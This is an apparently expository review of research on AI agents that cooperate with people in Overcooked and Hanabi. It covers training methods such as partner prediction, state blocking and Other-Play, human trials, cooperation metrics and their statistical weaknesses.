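Here ρ is a partner from the pool. The designers of cross-environment cooperation had tried to combine varied kitchens with varied partners and had not got good results. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second task, in which the agent predicts what the kitchen will look like one step later. A network compresses the game so far into a summary zₜ, and the prediction loss is

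L = E[−log p(sₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ)]

The agent knows its own action aₜ but not its partner's. Predicting the next state sₜ₊₁ well requires anticipating what the partner will do, so this task encourages the agent to keep useful information about the partner in zₜ. Training maximises J − λL, where λ sets the importance of prediction.

#### What the agent learned about its partners

Zhang and colleagues could tell from the agent's internal summary whether an artificial partner was an early, middle or late version, and their accuracy improved during the game. The agent also used this information to choose its actions. In one situation in Coordination Ring, one pot held two onions and a nearer pot held one. The agent tended to put its onion in the nearer pot when its partner was well trained and so likely to add the third, but to complete the other pot when its partner was poorly trained.

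The evidence with people is weaker. The agent predicted their movements better than chance, and its estimate of their skill loosely matched their self-reported experience. Its predictions were also more accurate in games with higher scores. That doesn't show that prediction caused the higher scores, because skilled players may be easier to predict.

#### The trial with 73 people

Zhang and colleagues assigned each of 73 participants to the Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit layout, where they played one 200-step game with each of six agents. Across the two layouts, Cross Environment Co-Play had a significantly higher average score than the other five agents. Participants also rated it as adapting to them more, getting in their way less and frustrating them less than the others did.

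The single-kitchen agents had an advantage in the comparison because they had trained separately on each test layout, while the two agents trained across kitchens had seen neither. That an agent can still lose with this advantage when working with people suggests that practising one layout for longer brings little benefit with them if it only reinforces the same routines.

The comparison with cross-environment cooperation can't separate the effect of varied partners from the effect of prediction. Removing prediction lowered Cross Environment Co-Play's scores with unfamiliar artificial partners, but people did not play with the version without prediction.

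Variety among the partners doesn't explain the result by itself either. Zhang and colleagues compared four partner pools on a measure of variety that removes each partner's own randomness. The Cross Environment Co-Play pool was the least varied, at 0.299. CoMeDi's was the most varied, at 0.429, but its agent scored lower with people.

### Why the trials do not give one ranking

Each new method came out best overall in its own trial. But the trials used different rivals, kitchens and versions of the game.

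| Method | People | Rivals in the human trial | Kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-utility self-play | 60 | Fictitious co-play, maximum entropy, one other population method | Three original, two with tomatoes |
| CoMeDi | 25 | Self-play, a pool with varied actions, CoMeDi without mixed-play | Cramped Room, Coordination Ring |
| COLE | 130 | Self-play, population-based training, fictitious co-play, maximum entropy | All five original |
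| GOAT | 40 | BR-BC, fictitious co-play, maximum entropy, CoMeDi, GAMMA | Counter Circuit, Multi-strategy Counter |
| TALENTS | 119 | Plain best response, GAMMA | Three in a modified game |
| Cross Environment Co-Play | 73 | Fictitious co-play, maximum entropy, CoMeDi, PACE (an agent trained to identify its partner), cross-environment cooperation | Coordination Ring, Counter Circuit |

A rival that appears in several rows may not be the same agent in each, because the team that develops a new method usually trains the rivals too. Its training choices can affect scores more than the difference between methods does. In Asymmetric Advantages, the best published scores with the human proxy had been 141 from one starting position and 85 from the other. The fictitious co-play agent that the hidden-utility researchers trained scored 283 and 204, an improvement far larger than their new method's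 lead over the strongest rival in the same kitchen. Pool sizes also vary. The maximum-entropy agent had a pool of 36 in the hidden-utility trial but a population of five in the COLE trial.

Researchers also choose kitchens where they expect their method to matter, which is reasonable but affects the results. Distant Tomato tests whether an agent can follow an inefficient preference, and Multi-strategy Counter tests whether it can follow a change of recipe. An agent could be excellent at one and poor at the other. In Coordination Ring, a steady route can suit people who are able to learn it but fail with partners who can't.

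Comparisons within a single trial are more reliable when they hold most things constant. The cleanest is between CoMeDi with and without mixed-play. The hidden-utility agent and the agents compared with it had partner pools of the same size and the same amount of training, so their results mainly reflect which partners were in the pool. TALENTS shared a pool with the agents it was compared with, and GOAT and GAMMA shared a way of generating partners. Each comparison supports a conclusion about one design choice in particular kitchens.

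The results in the table can't be combined to find an overall winner. The three most recent human trials didn't include hidden-utility self-play or COLE, and no trial in the table compares GOAT, TALENTS and Cross Environment Co-Play with one another. GOAT and TALENTS both beat GAMMA, but in different versions of the game and against GAMMA agents trained with different partners, so their leads over GAMMA don't show which would do better with the same person in the same kitchen.

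## Measuring cooperation in Overcooked beyond the score

A team's score measures how much soup it delivered, but a person who works around a clumsy agent can earn as many points as one whose agent helps. Researchers therefore also ask people how the game felt and count events such as collisions. More recently, they have started to trace which of one player's actions made the other player's actions possible. The results don't always match the score or each other.

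### Trust, fluency and workload

In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) asked 50 participants about trust (their willingness to rely on the partner), fluency (how smoothly the two players' actions meshed) and workload (how demanding the game felt). After every game, participants completed the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload survey. After four games in one kitchen, they answered several longer questionnaires, including the Human-Robot Collaborative Fluency Assessment, which comes from research on people working with robots.

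Other researchers ask far fewer questions. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked people after each of 35 short games only how far they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that "The AI partner and I coordinated well as a team". They call the answers coordination fluency. One question is easy to repeat, but researchers can't tell how much the answers reflect smooth movement and how much they reflect satisfaction with the score.

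Even a long questionnaire records only what people noticed. In the COLE trial, people gave good ratings to an agent with a fixed anticlockwise route, although they were the ones adapting to it. A low workload rating is also ambiguous, since the partner may have helped or may have done everything while the person watched.

Behavioural measures don't depend on opinion, but they also need interpretation. A chef who stands still may be in the way or waiting for a soup that is nearly ready. An agent may avoid collisions only because it stays in a corner. Trust is the hardest of the three to observe. Researchers can check whether people choose the same partner again or leave a job for the partner, but people also leave jobs undone because they are busy.

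#### Collisions in the state-blocking trial

Kang and colleagues' trial illustrates how a behavioural measure can overlap with the score. Their method, state blocking, makes training partners take detours. The training program picks a situation s̃ from earlier games and penalises the partners for coming close to it. With one blocked situation, a partner's reward becomes

r̃ = r − α / (‖s′ − s̃‖ + ε)

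Here r is the ordinary reward, s′ is the situation after the move, α sets the size of the penalty, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A pair that has to avoid its usual spot beside the pot learns another way to cook. The program gradually stops blocking situations the team needs, such as picking up a plate. The final agent trains with these partners and with copies of itself, and earns the ordinary reward.

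Forty people each played one-minute games with seven agents in all five original layouts. The state-blocking agent had the highest scores in every layout, the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest fluency ratings (p < .01 for the last two). Kang and colleagues tuned this agent's penalty and number of blocked situations for each layout, and their maximum-entropy agent had a pool of only four partners. The trial may therefore exaggerate the state-blocking method's lead.

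The collision figure is the number of blocked moves divided by the number of deliveries. Games with the state-blocking agent averaged 2.9 deliveries, and games with the self-play agent averaged 1.2. If both had the same number of collisions per game, the state-blocking agent's figure would still be almost 60% lower. Some of its advantage on this measure therefore comes from its higher score. Collisions per minute would depend less on the score.

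Kang and colleagues also counted how often players passed and received objects, and concluded that their state-blocking agent did more of both. The counts support this only for receiving, where their agent averaged 2.2 per game and the next best agent 1.9. Their agent averaged 1.4 passes, the same as GAMMA and slightly fewer than fictitious co-play's 1.5.

### Constructive interdependence

A pass doesn't help the team if the object then sits on a counter until the game ends. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, propose a measure that counts only passes that contribute to a delivered soup. They call such a pass a constructive interdependence.

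They describe each action a by the facts it requires and the facts it changes, using a notation from a 1971 planning system called STRIPS. The set pre(a) contains the facts that must be true before the action, and add(a) contains the facts that the action makes true. Two actions by different players i and j form an interdependence if

add(aⱼ at time t) ⊆ pre(aᵢ at time t + k)

Player j's action creates a condition that player i needs for a later action. Player j is the giver and player i is the receiver.

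Take two chefs on opposite sides of the counter in Counter Circuit:

1. Alice puts an onion on the counter. Her action makes the fact "onion on counter" true.
2. Bob picks up the onion. He could not have done so unless "onion on counter" was true, so the two actions form an interdependence.
3. Bob puts the onion in a pot, and the team later delivers the soup that contains it. The onion has reached the goal.
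4. Alice never gets the onion back in the same state, and Bob had not held it in that state before. The onion has not looped.

The interdependence is constructive because the onion reached the goal without looping. If Bob had moved the onion to another counter and left it there, or handed it back to Alice, the pass would have been an interdependence but not a constructive one. If he had ignored the onion, there would have been no interdependence, and Alice's action would count as an unanswered attempt at cooperation.

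The definition is not specific to kitchens. Biswas and colleagues also apply it to an imagined rescue in which a firefighter hands a medical kit to a nurse, who then treats a victim.

The measure tracks objects passed from one player to the other, so it misses other kinds of cooperation, such as stepping aside for a partner carrying a soup, going the same way round a loop, or filling one pot while the partner fills the other. It also counts needless passes, as long as the onion ends up in a delivered soup. The count of attempts is looser still, because it includes any onion left where the partner could take it, even if the player only put it down to free their hands for a dish.

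### What happened when students played

Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 university students, five for a pilot and 31 for the final study. Almost two thirds of the 36 had never played Overcooked. Each person was to play 16 one-minute rounds and answer six questions after each one. Their partners were four kinds of agent that had trained with pools of artificial partners: fictitious co-play, maximum entropy, hidden-utility self-play and COLE.

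The researchers chose one layout where the chefs have to cooperate, Forced Coordination, and one where they can work separately, Counter Circuit. The correlation between a team's points and its constructive interdependencies was 0.81 in Forced Coordination and 0.19 in Counter Circuit. Squaring these correlations gives the proportion of variation the two measures share, about 66% in Forced Coordination and 4% in Counter Circuit.

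In Forced Coordination, the score and the number of constructive interdependencies are almost certain to correlate strongly. The chef beside the pots can't reach the onions or dishes, so the other chef has to pass three onions and a dish for every soup. Those four passes count as four constructive interdependencies, and a soup is worth 20 points, so there is one interdependence for every five points. The averages for human-AI teams are close to this ratio, at 60.6 points and 12.1 interdependencies with the hidden-utility agent and 56.9 points and 11.4 interdependencies with COLE. The new measure therefore adds little to the score in this layout, and researchers can learn something new from it only where passing is optional.

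In Counter Circuit, people and agents seldom passed anything useful:

| Agent | Points with the human proxy | Points with people | Constructive interdependencies with people | People's attempts left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-utility self-play | 160 | 41 | 1.4 | 81% |
| Maximum entropy | 140 | 50 | 0.9 | 82% |
| COLE | 100 | 76 | 1.9 | 70% |
| Fictitious co-play | 100 | 23 | 1.0 | 98% |

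Teams with COLE delivered almost four soups per round, with about one useful pass for every two soups. The agents left 70% to 98% of people's attempts unanswered in Counter Circuit, compared with 37% to 41% in Forced Coordination. The two ranges aren't quite comparable. In Forced Coordination, a person on the side with the onions has no other use for them, so leaving one on the counter is nearly always an offer. In Counter Circuit, the person could have another reason for leaving it there.

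#### A different ranking with people

The table also gives reason to doubt the human proxy as a way to choose agents. In Counter Circuit, the hidden-utility agent scored highest with the proxy, and COLE tied for last. With people, COLE came first by a wide margin and the hidden-utility agent dropped to third.

The drop in points is harder to interpret than the change in ranking. Rounds with people lasted 60 seconds, but Biswas and colleagues do not report how long the games with the proxy lasted, so the hidden-utility agent's fall from 160 to 41 points could partly reflect shorter games. Shorter games alone would be less likely to move COLE from joint last to first, although they could favour an agent that starts quickly.

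The proxy results also show signs of errors or rounding. All eight averages, four for each layout, are exact multiples of 20, which would be unlikely if they came from many varied games. The maximum-entropy agent has the same interdependence figures with the proxy as with a copy of itself, 1.05 in Counter Circuit and 29.5 in Forced Coordination, even though its scores differ. The results with people look more plausible, but the paper gives no margin of error for them. The change in ranking is a good reason to test agents with people, but it is weaker evidence that COLE is the better method.

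#### What the students thought of their partners

Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) include the questionnaire results in the longer version of their paper, which they posted online. On a five-point scale where 3 is neutral, people playing Counter Circuit gave an average of 3.33 to the statement that their partner had responded to their attempts to work together, and 3.31 to the statement that the partner had tried to work with them. Both averages are significantly above neutral (p = .003 and p = .006), but the tests seem to treat the 169 ratings as independent even though each person gave several.

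People therefore mildly agreed that their partners responded, while the agents ignored most of the onions people put down. Biswas and colleagues see this as a limitation of questionnaires, since people can feel that a partner is cooperating when the team isn't using a cooperative strategy. But participants may have been judging behavior that the measure leaves out, such as whether the agent moved aside or brought a dish when a soup was ready. They may also not have intended most of those onions for the agent to use. Participants reported in the questionnaire whether they had tried to work with their partner, and comparing those answers with the game logs for each round would help to separate these explanations.

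### Whether working separately is a fault

Two cooks who each make their own soup may be a good team. Some of Biswas and colleagues' results suggest that low interdependence in Counter Circuit lowered scores only slightly, although they treat it as a failing of the agents. When each agent played with a copy of itself, COLE and the hidden-utility agent both scored 120, but COLE had 10.2 constructive interdependencies and the hidden-utility agent had 1.8. Among the teams with people, those with the fictitious co-play agent had the highest number of useful passes per soup, about 0.9, and the lowest score.

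The researchers also tried rewarding agents for passing. They changed the training reward to

r = r_task + α × r_teaming

where r_teaming is based on the number of constructive interdependencies and α is 0.3. Three kinds of agent learned to pass more, and their scores stayed about the same. Biswas and colleagues take this as good news because cooperation increased at no cost. It also means that the extra passes brought no clear benefit, at least with artificial partners over a fairly short training run of 5 million steps. People did not play with these agents, so it is unknown whether they would have found them more helpful.

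A test with a scripted partner gives a better reason for concern. In the Counter Circuit layout, the partner kept putting onions on the counter, and the agent had to pick them up, cook them and serve the soup. Over 50 runs, COLE averaged 36 points and the maximum-entropy agent 43, while the hidden-utility and fictitious co-play agents scored nothing. These last two were unable to use the help their partner offered. A preference for working alone wouldn't explain their scores, because an agent with that preference should still have delivered some soup. The partner may have blocked the way to the onion dispensers, but the agents could then have taken onions from the counter.

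Paleja and colleagues describe a similar failure in Coordination Ring, using one of the agents that Carroll's team had put online. A person started passing onions over the counter to avoid walking round the loop. The agent stood still for about 80% of the remaining time, and the team scored nothing. When the person followed the agent's routine of working separately and moving clockwise, the team scored 40. This is one demonstration and not a controlled test, but it suggests that an agent can fail to cooperate with a partner who doesn't adopt its routine.

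#### A kitchen where passing pays

Whether working separately is a fault depends on how much a team would gain by passing ingredients. Paleja and colleagues designed a kitchen called Optional Collaboration to make that gain clear. A soup that mixes onions and tomatoes earns 50 points and a soup with only one of them earns 30, but making mixed soups efficiently requires passing ingredients across a central counter. They programmed two fixed teams. The team that passed ingredients scored 408 in 200 time steps, and the team whose members worked separately scored 306.

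Passing therefore earned a third more points, even though it took extra time. The fictitious co-play agent didn't learn to pass. It averaged 295 with its training partners, about the same as the team that worked separately, and people who played with it didn't score much higher. Low interdependence is a weakness in this kitchen because the agent has missed a better joint plan.

Paleja and colleagues suspect that the cause is the agent's training, in which a third of its partners act at random and leave it to do all the work. If they are right, the weak partners that make fictitious co-play robust with unfamiliar people also teach it not to rely on those people. The researchers did not test this by removing the random partners and measuring how often the agent passed.

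### Partners that people can change

If an agent has learned to work alone but its human partner would rather pass onions, one solution is to let the person change the agent. Paleja and colleagues tested this with agents that use a small decision tree. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the kitchen, such as what the partner is holding, and each path ends in a choice of jobs, such as fetching an onion. People can read such a tree, unlike a neural network.

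The researchers divided their 50 participants into five groups of ten. Everyone played four games in Forced Coordination and four in Optional Collaboration, and the groups differed in what happened between games:

- One group could edit the agent's tree, changing its questions, its actions and their probabilities.
- In another, the agent retrained itself for five minutes using the person's recent play, then displayed its new tree.
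- A third group could look at the tree but not change it.
- A fourth played with the same fixed tree without seeing it.
- The last group played with a fictitious co-play agent, which used a neural network.

In Optional Collaboration, people who could edit the tree scored higher than people who could only look at it, and they also improved significantly over the four games. The group whose agent retrained itself improved significantly too. Seeing the tree made no measurable difference on its own. In Forced Coordination, no group improved significantly.

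Fictitious co-play still had the best scores overall, beating all the tree-based groups in Forced Coordination and all except the editing group in Optional Collaboration. It also started with an advantage, since the neural network averaged 295 points and the tree 171 with their training partners in Optional Collaboration. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether people would gain from editing an agent that was already good.

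The ratings partly followed the scores. In Optional Collaboration, people trusted the fictitious co-play agent more than the tree that retrained itself or the tree they couldn't see. But people who could edit their agent found the teamwork more fluent than those two tree groups did, and their ratings did not differ significantly from those of the fictitious co-play group. With ten people per group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference. Editing didn't suit everyone. People familiar with decision trees improved more, and the editing tool's usability ratings averaged 58 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 28.

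#### Controls for two jobs

McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, tried a simpler kind of control. Their agent trains with extra rewards for certain jobs, and the size of these rewards changes from game to game:

r′ = r + Σₖ ψₖ(s, a | ωₖ)

Each ψₖ is a reward for one job, such as putting an onion in a pot, and the weight ωₖ sets how much the agent gains or loses by doing it. Hidden-utility self-play gives its training partners similar preferences. Here the final agent also has them and receives the weights as input, so it learns a different way of playing for each setting of the weights. A person can then change its behaviour by choosing "encourage", "neutral" or "discourage" for a job.

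The researchers first checked that the agent was a reasonable partner without the controls. Fifty-nine people compared it with a self-play agent, with all the weights set to neutral. It scored higher and was more popular in four of the five original layouts, all except Forced Coordination. In that layout, the agent always stood on the side with the pots, where one chef does all the rewarded jobs. Its partner, who passed the supplies, did none of those jobs, so changing the weights did not give the agent more varied partners to practise with.

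In the main experiment, 116 people each played two layouts. They had three rounds with an agent whose settings they could choose, three with an agent whose settings they could see but not change, and three with an agent whose settings were hidden. After each round, they rated their partner on a 21-step scale. The table shows how ratings of the first two agents differed from ratings of the hidden-settings agent at the same score, and how much one more point of score changed the rating.

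| | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings visible but fixed | +1.76 | +0.39 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Settings chosen by the person | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
| One more point of score | +0.90 | +1.25 | +1.23 |

Each point is one delivered dish, so being able to set the partner's behaviour raised ratings of effectiveness and enjoyment slightly more than an extra dish did. Seeing the settings accounted for most of the gain in predictability ratings but did little for effectiveness or enjoyment, so people evidently wanted more than information about what the agent would do.

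McDonald and Gonzalez separated the effect of control from the effect of score, so their study is some of the clearest evidence in Overcooked that people care about more than points. It doesn't fully explain why control mattered. People may enjoy being in charge, or they may have chosen settings that fitted the way they wanted to play. They also rated the agent as more effective and enjoyable when they thought it had followed its settings, and this effect was stronger when they had chosen the settings themselves.

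For a final round in each layout, participants could choose which kind of partner to play with, and most chose the one they could control. In three layouts they tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, even when another setting scored as well or better on average. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as a preference for a predictable partner over a higher score. That is possible, but participants earned a bonus for every dish, and after only three rounds with the controls, some may not have known which setting was best.

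#### Who delivers the soup

In Counter Circuit, many of the people with controls told the agent to fill pots and not to deliver, so they did the serving themselves. A similar division of work developed without controls in the Cramped Room trial that McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) report in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*. The 23 people in that trial each played 20 games with a self-play agent, and their teams' scores stayed level. Scores rose steadily among 18 pairs of people who played the same number of games.

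The researchers suggest that people with an AI partner probably improved too, but that this hardly affected the total because the agent could already do most of the work. They present the trial as a demonstration of their software, not a definitive experiment. The delivery counts don't show why people took over the serving; people may have liked serving the soup or become quick enough to reach it before the agent did.

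## The Hanabi agent that experienced players disliked

In most of the Overcooked trials, the agent that scored best with people also had the best ratings. Siu and colleagues got a different result with Hanabi in 2021, when they had 29 people play with two agents, one trained by reinforcement learning and one that followed hand-written rules. The scores did not differ significantly, but people strongly preferred the rule-based agent. The learned agent used Other-Play, a method that Hu and colleagues had designed for working with unfamiliar partners.

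### How self-play produces private signals

A Hanabi team doesn't get enough hints to describe every card, so a good hint has to convey more than its literal content. Two copies of an agent that learn together can give a hint any extra meaning. Early in training, both copies act almost at random, and one might happen to name yellow a few times just before the other plays its second card and earns a point. Training then makes both moves more likely. The more reliably the partner responds this way, the more useful it becomes to name yellow whenever the second card is playable. Eventually, "yellow" can mean "play your second card" even if that card is green.

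A separate training run starts from different random choices and can settle on a different code. If each of the five colours stands for a different one of the five card positions, there are 5! = 120 possible codes. Two codes picked at random agree on an average of one colour out of five.

The Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), the self-play agent with the clashing colour hints mentioned earlier, averaged 24.0 out of 25 points with its own copy and 2.5 with agents from other training runs. Leaving out the worst of the 12 trained models raises the cross-play score to 3.0, the figure Siu and colleagues quote.

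Bard and colleagues had already seen this with a different algorithm. One of their agents named a colour to tell its partner that the fourth card was probably safe to discard. Another used different colours to indicate which card to play. The best of these agents averaged 22.7 points with a copy of itself, but pairs of agents from separate training runs often scored close to zero. Bard and colleagues score a lost game as zero, which makes these failures look more severe.

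Agents do not always develop private signals, however. Bard and colleagues also trained agents with an algorithm called Rainbow, and those from different runs played much alike. Their hints mostly named numbers, typically to mean that the partner's newest card was playable. These agents could remember only the previous move, which the researchers suspect made elaborate codes less likely.

### Other-Play

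Other-Play relies on Hanabi's colours being interchangeable. Swapping all the red cards with the blue ones would leave the game unchanged. The numbers are not interchangeable, because the stacks run from 1 to 5 and the deck has more 1s than 5s. Two strangers therefore have no shared reason to give yellow a special meaning, though both have reason to expect that a 1 is playable at the start of the game.

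Let φ be one of the 120 ways of renaming the five colours, and let φ(π) be the policy π with its colours renamed. If π names red in some situation, φ(π) names φ(red) in the renamed version of that situation. Self-play maximises S(π, π), the agent's score with its own copy. Other-Play maximises the average score with all the renamed copies:

J(π) = (1/120) Σ_φ S(π, φ(π))

Before each game, the training program gives each player its own random renaming of the colors, so it doesn't have to work through all 120 renamings for every update. If one player's red is the other's green, then when the first player names red, the second receives a green hint about the same cards. Otherwise, training works as in ordinary self-play.

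#### A small example

Suppose Bob should play either his newest card or his oldest, and only Alice can see which. Only two colours are in play, and she can always name either. They could use a code in which red means "newest" and blue means "oldest", which works every time if both players know it. Or Alice could name the colour of the right card, and Bob could play the card she points out. This works nine times out of ten, because the two cards are occasionally the same colour and she then points out both.

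| Correct plays out of 10 | Both use the same colour names | Red and blue swapped for Bob | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour code | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Pointing | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Self-play selects the code, which scores 10 against 9 for pointing. Other-Play selects pointing, because swapping the colours lowers the code's score to 5 but doesn't change which cards a pointing hint picks out. With five colours, a code that gives each colour its own meaning does even worse. A colour keeps its name in only 24 of the 120 renamings, so the message would get through about one time in five.

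#### Results with artificial partners

Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to two versions of SAD, the basic agent and one that also had to predict whether a card was playable, safe to discard or unknown. They trained 12 models of each version, using three random seeds for each of four network designs.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
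| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with prediction and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-Play raised the basic agent's cross-play score by almost 13 points without lowering its self-play score much, but the prediction task alone raised the cross-play score by 15 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that predicting cards encourages agents to act on what they actually know, which makes them more compatible with each other. The agent that people later played with was trained with both methods, so Other-Play's renaming of the colours doesn't fully explain its compatibility.

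#### The first test with people

In the trial at the board game club, each of the 20 players played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent from earlier research. People averaged 15.75 points with Other-Play and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with Other-Play and 85% of games with the self-play agent. On the 20 decks that both agents played, Other-Play did better on 15, worse on three and equally well on two (p = .004).

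The self-play agent in this trial scored 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in random seed, while other self-play agents had averaged 2.5 with partners they hadn't trained with. It still did poorly with people, so good scores with closely related agents are weak evidence that an agent can play with people. The two agents in the trial also came from different training projects, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of renaming the colours.

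The scores include points from lost games, which count as zero under the published rules. By those rules, people would have scored in 11 of their 20 games with Other-Play and in three of the 20 with its rival. For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average of 17 points for pairs of people on an online Hanabi site. Those pairs may have been more experienced, so the comparison shows only that Other-Play's score was respectable. Hu and colleagues describe their results with people as preliminary.

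### What Other-Play assumes about its partner

Other-Play prepares an agent for a partner that has trained in the same way but may have different names for the colours, and people haven't trained that way. Siu and colleagues point out that Hanabi players often agree on conventions before a game and discuss what went wrong afterwards. They arrive with habits the agent has never encountered, and they expect to adjust them over several games.

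Other-Play also removes only some arbitrary habits. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) describes it as removing conventions that depend on symmetry. A rule that treats all colours alike doesn't depend on the symmetry between them, so it survives. Hu and colleagues found one Other-Play agent that used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Renaming the colours doesn't disrupt that signal, because every colour hint means the same thing.

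A more cooperative Other-Play agent had milder habits. It tended to name a colour to mean "save this card", or to name a colour and then a number to make clear which card it meant. Hu and colleagues found these habits easy to understand but note that experienced players don't usually play this way.

#### Two equally good answers

Two agents trained with Other-Play can still end up with different conventions. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a game of two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players gain a point if they pull the same lever and lose one if they don't. They see each other's choice after the first round.

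Since the levers are interchangeable, the players can only guess in the first round. If they match, they can coordinate in the second round by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they don't match, they guess again. Both plans average half a point, because a guess is worth zero on average, and half the time the players match in the first round and earn a guaranteed point in the second. Other-Play therefore provides no basis for choosing between the two plans.

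But if one player repeats and the other switches, they always fail in the second round after succeeding in the first, and their average falls to minus half a point. In the experiments, separate training runs learned the two plans about equally often. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the same problem may explain why basic SAD with Other-Play still scored over eight points less in cross-play than in self-play.

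Treutlein and colleagues propose a rule for choosing between tied plans, and prove that it solves the problem if everyone adopts the same rule. But that rule can be arbitrary, which is what zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid. They mention a preference for simplicity as a more natural tie-breaker, since it would favour repeating a choice that worked. Most people would probably repeat it too, but nothing in Other-Play's training gives it that preference. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extends the method to equivalences that go beyond relabelling, which removes more arbitrary choices but still doesn't teach an agent which choices people find natural.

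### SmartBot, the rule-based rival

SmartBot is a hand-written program by Arthur O'Dwyer. It keeps track of what everyone knows about each player's cards, then adds what it can work out from its own view of the table. Suppose its partner has told it that one of its cards is blue, and SmartBot can see every blue card except the one the blue stack needs next, whether in the partner's hand, on the table or in the discard pile. Its own blue card must be the missing one, so it is safe to play. The partner can't see their own hand, so they don't know that SmartBot has worked this out. SmartBot plays the card, and the partner doesn't have to use another hint on it.

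According to Bard and colleagues, SmartBot averages 22.99 points in two-player games with a copy of itself and gets a perfect score in about 30% of them. But it assumes its partner follows the same rules, and it can misread the moves of one that doesn't. It may even conclude that one of its own cards can't be any card in the game. When Bard and colleagues paired it with one of their learned agents, SmartBot crashed every time because the agent made moves it considered impossible. With simple fixes for the crashes, the pair scored zero.

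SmartBot was therefore not an obvious partner for people. Siu and colleagues found no earlier test of it with people or other kinds of agent. They chose it because it had the best self-play score of any rule-based agent with readily available code, and chose Other-Play because it had the best cross-play score of any agent. They expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it.

### The trial with 29 people

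After a short practice game, each participant played three games with one agent and three with the other. Siu and colleagues didn't reveal which agent was which, and they varied which one came first. The sessions took place by video call. Each participant received a $10 gift card, and the highest scorer received another worth $50.

The participants answered three kinds of questionnaire:

- After every game, they rated 12 statements on a seven-point scale. These covered how well they, the agent and the team were playing, whether the player and the agent understood each other, and whether they trusted the agent and felt comfortable with it.
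- After each set of three games, they completed the NASA Task Load Index, the workload survey that Paleja and colleagues also used in Overcooked.
- At the end, they compared the two agents directly on eight questions, including which they preferred, trusted more and understood better.

Each person played six games, so the results were not 174 independent observations. Siu and colleagues therefore used a mixed-effects model, which separates the effects they wanted to measure from lasting differences between people. In simplified form, the model for a score or rating is

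y = β₀ + β₁(agent) + β₂(experience) + β₃(set) + β₄(game) + interactions + uᵢ + ε

The term uᵢ is participant i's tendency to score or rate higher or lower than others, and ε is the remaining variation. The β values measure how much each factor matters. The interactions let the effect of one factor depend on another, so researchers can test whether experienced players react to an agent differently from newcomers.

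#### Scores

Neither the choice of agent (t(158) = 0.374, p = .709) nor the players' experience had a significant effect on the score. The high p-value doesn't prove that the agents were equally good. To show that, the researchers would have needed to choose the largest difference they considered unimportant and rule out anything larger.

The trial was too small to rule out a modest difference. Ten of the 29 people had totals that differed by at least 17 points between the agents, or almost six points a game. With so much variation between people, an average difference of one or two points a game could easily go unnoticed. Siu and colleagues, unlike Hu and colleagues, also did not give both agents the same decks, which added to the uncertainty.

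Individual scores also differed much more between the two agents than the similar averages suggest. Of the ten people with the largest differences, six scored higher with Other-Play and four with SmartBot. The person with the largest difference, 57 points over three games, scored higher with SmartBot, but the next four scored higher with Other-Play. Some people evidently worked far better with one agent than the other, although luck with the cards must account for part of this.

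#### Direct comparisons

People significantly favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight final questions. They preferred it, trusted it more, understood it better and felt that it understood them better. They also considered it the better player and the more reliable partner, and thought it had a better grasp of the game. Opinion was divided on the eighth question, about mental workload.

Because they tested eight questions, the researchers applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest p-value with .05/8, the next smallest with .05/7, and so on. All seven preferences for SmartBot remained statistically significant.

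MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the researchers worked, states in an article about the trial that all 29 participants clearly preferred SmartBot, the rule-based agent. The paper makes a weaker claim. Its tests show that the average answer favored SmartBot, which could be true even if some participants disagreed.

The ratings after each game were less one-sided. People reported better teamwork with SmartBot (p = .011) and felt more comfortable with it (p = .001), but their trust in the two agents did not differ significantly. When they later had to choose which agent they trusted more, they favoured SmartBot. The direct choice may have revealed a difference that people didn't express when rating one game at a time.

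### Experienced players and novices

The ratings depended heavily on the player's experience. Siu and colleagues split the participants into 19 "experts", who rated their own experience above five out of seven, and ten "novices", who rated it five or lower. The experts rated Other-Play much lower than SmartBot, while the novices rated the two agents about the same.

The pattern appeared in five of the 12 statements:

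| Statement about the game | p-value for the interaction between agent and experience |
|---|---|
| The team is playing well | .039 |
| The agent and I have good teamwork | .003 |
| I understand the agent's intentions | .024 |
| The agent does not understand my intentions | .002 |
| I feel comfortable playing with this agent | < .001 |

The researchers report no correction for multiple tests on these ratings. The results for teamwork, comfort and whether the agent understood the player would still meet a corrected threshold of about .004 (.05 divided by 12), but the other two results are less secure.

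Experts rated Other-Play lower than novices did, by more than a standard deviation on four of the five statements and by about three quarters of a standard deviation on the fifth. The experts were not simply harsher judges, because the two groups gave SmartBot similar ratings on all five statements. These comparisons treat each person's three ratings as independent, which overstates the certainty, but the differences for Other-Play are large.

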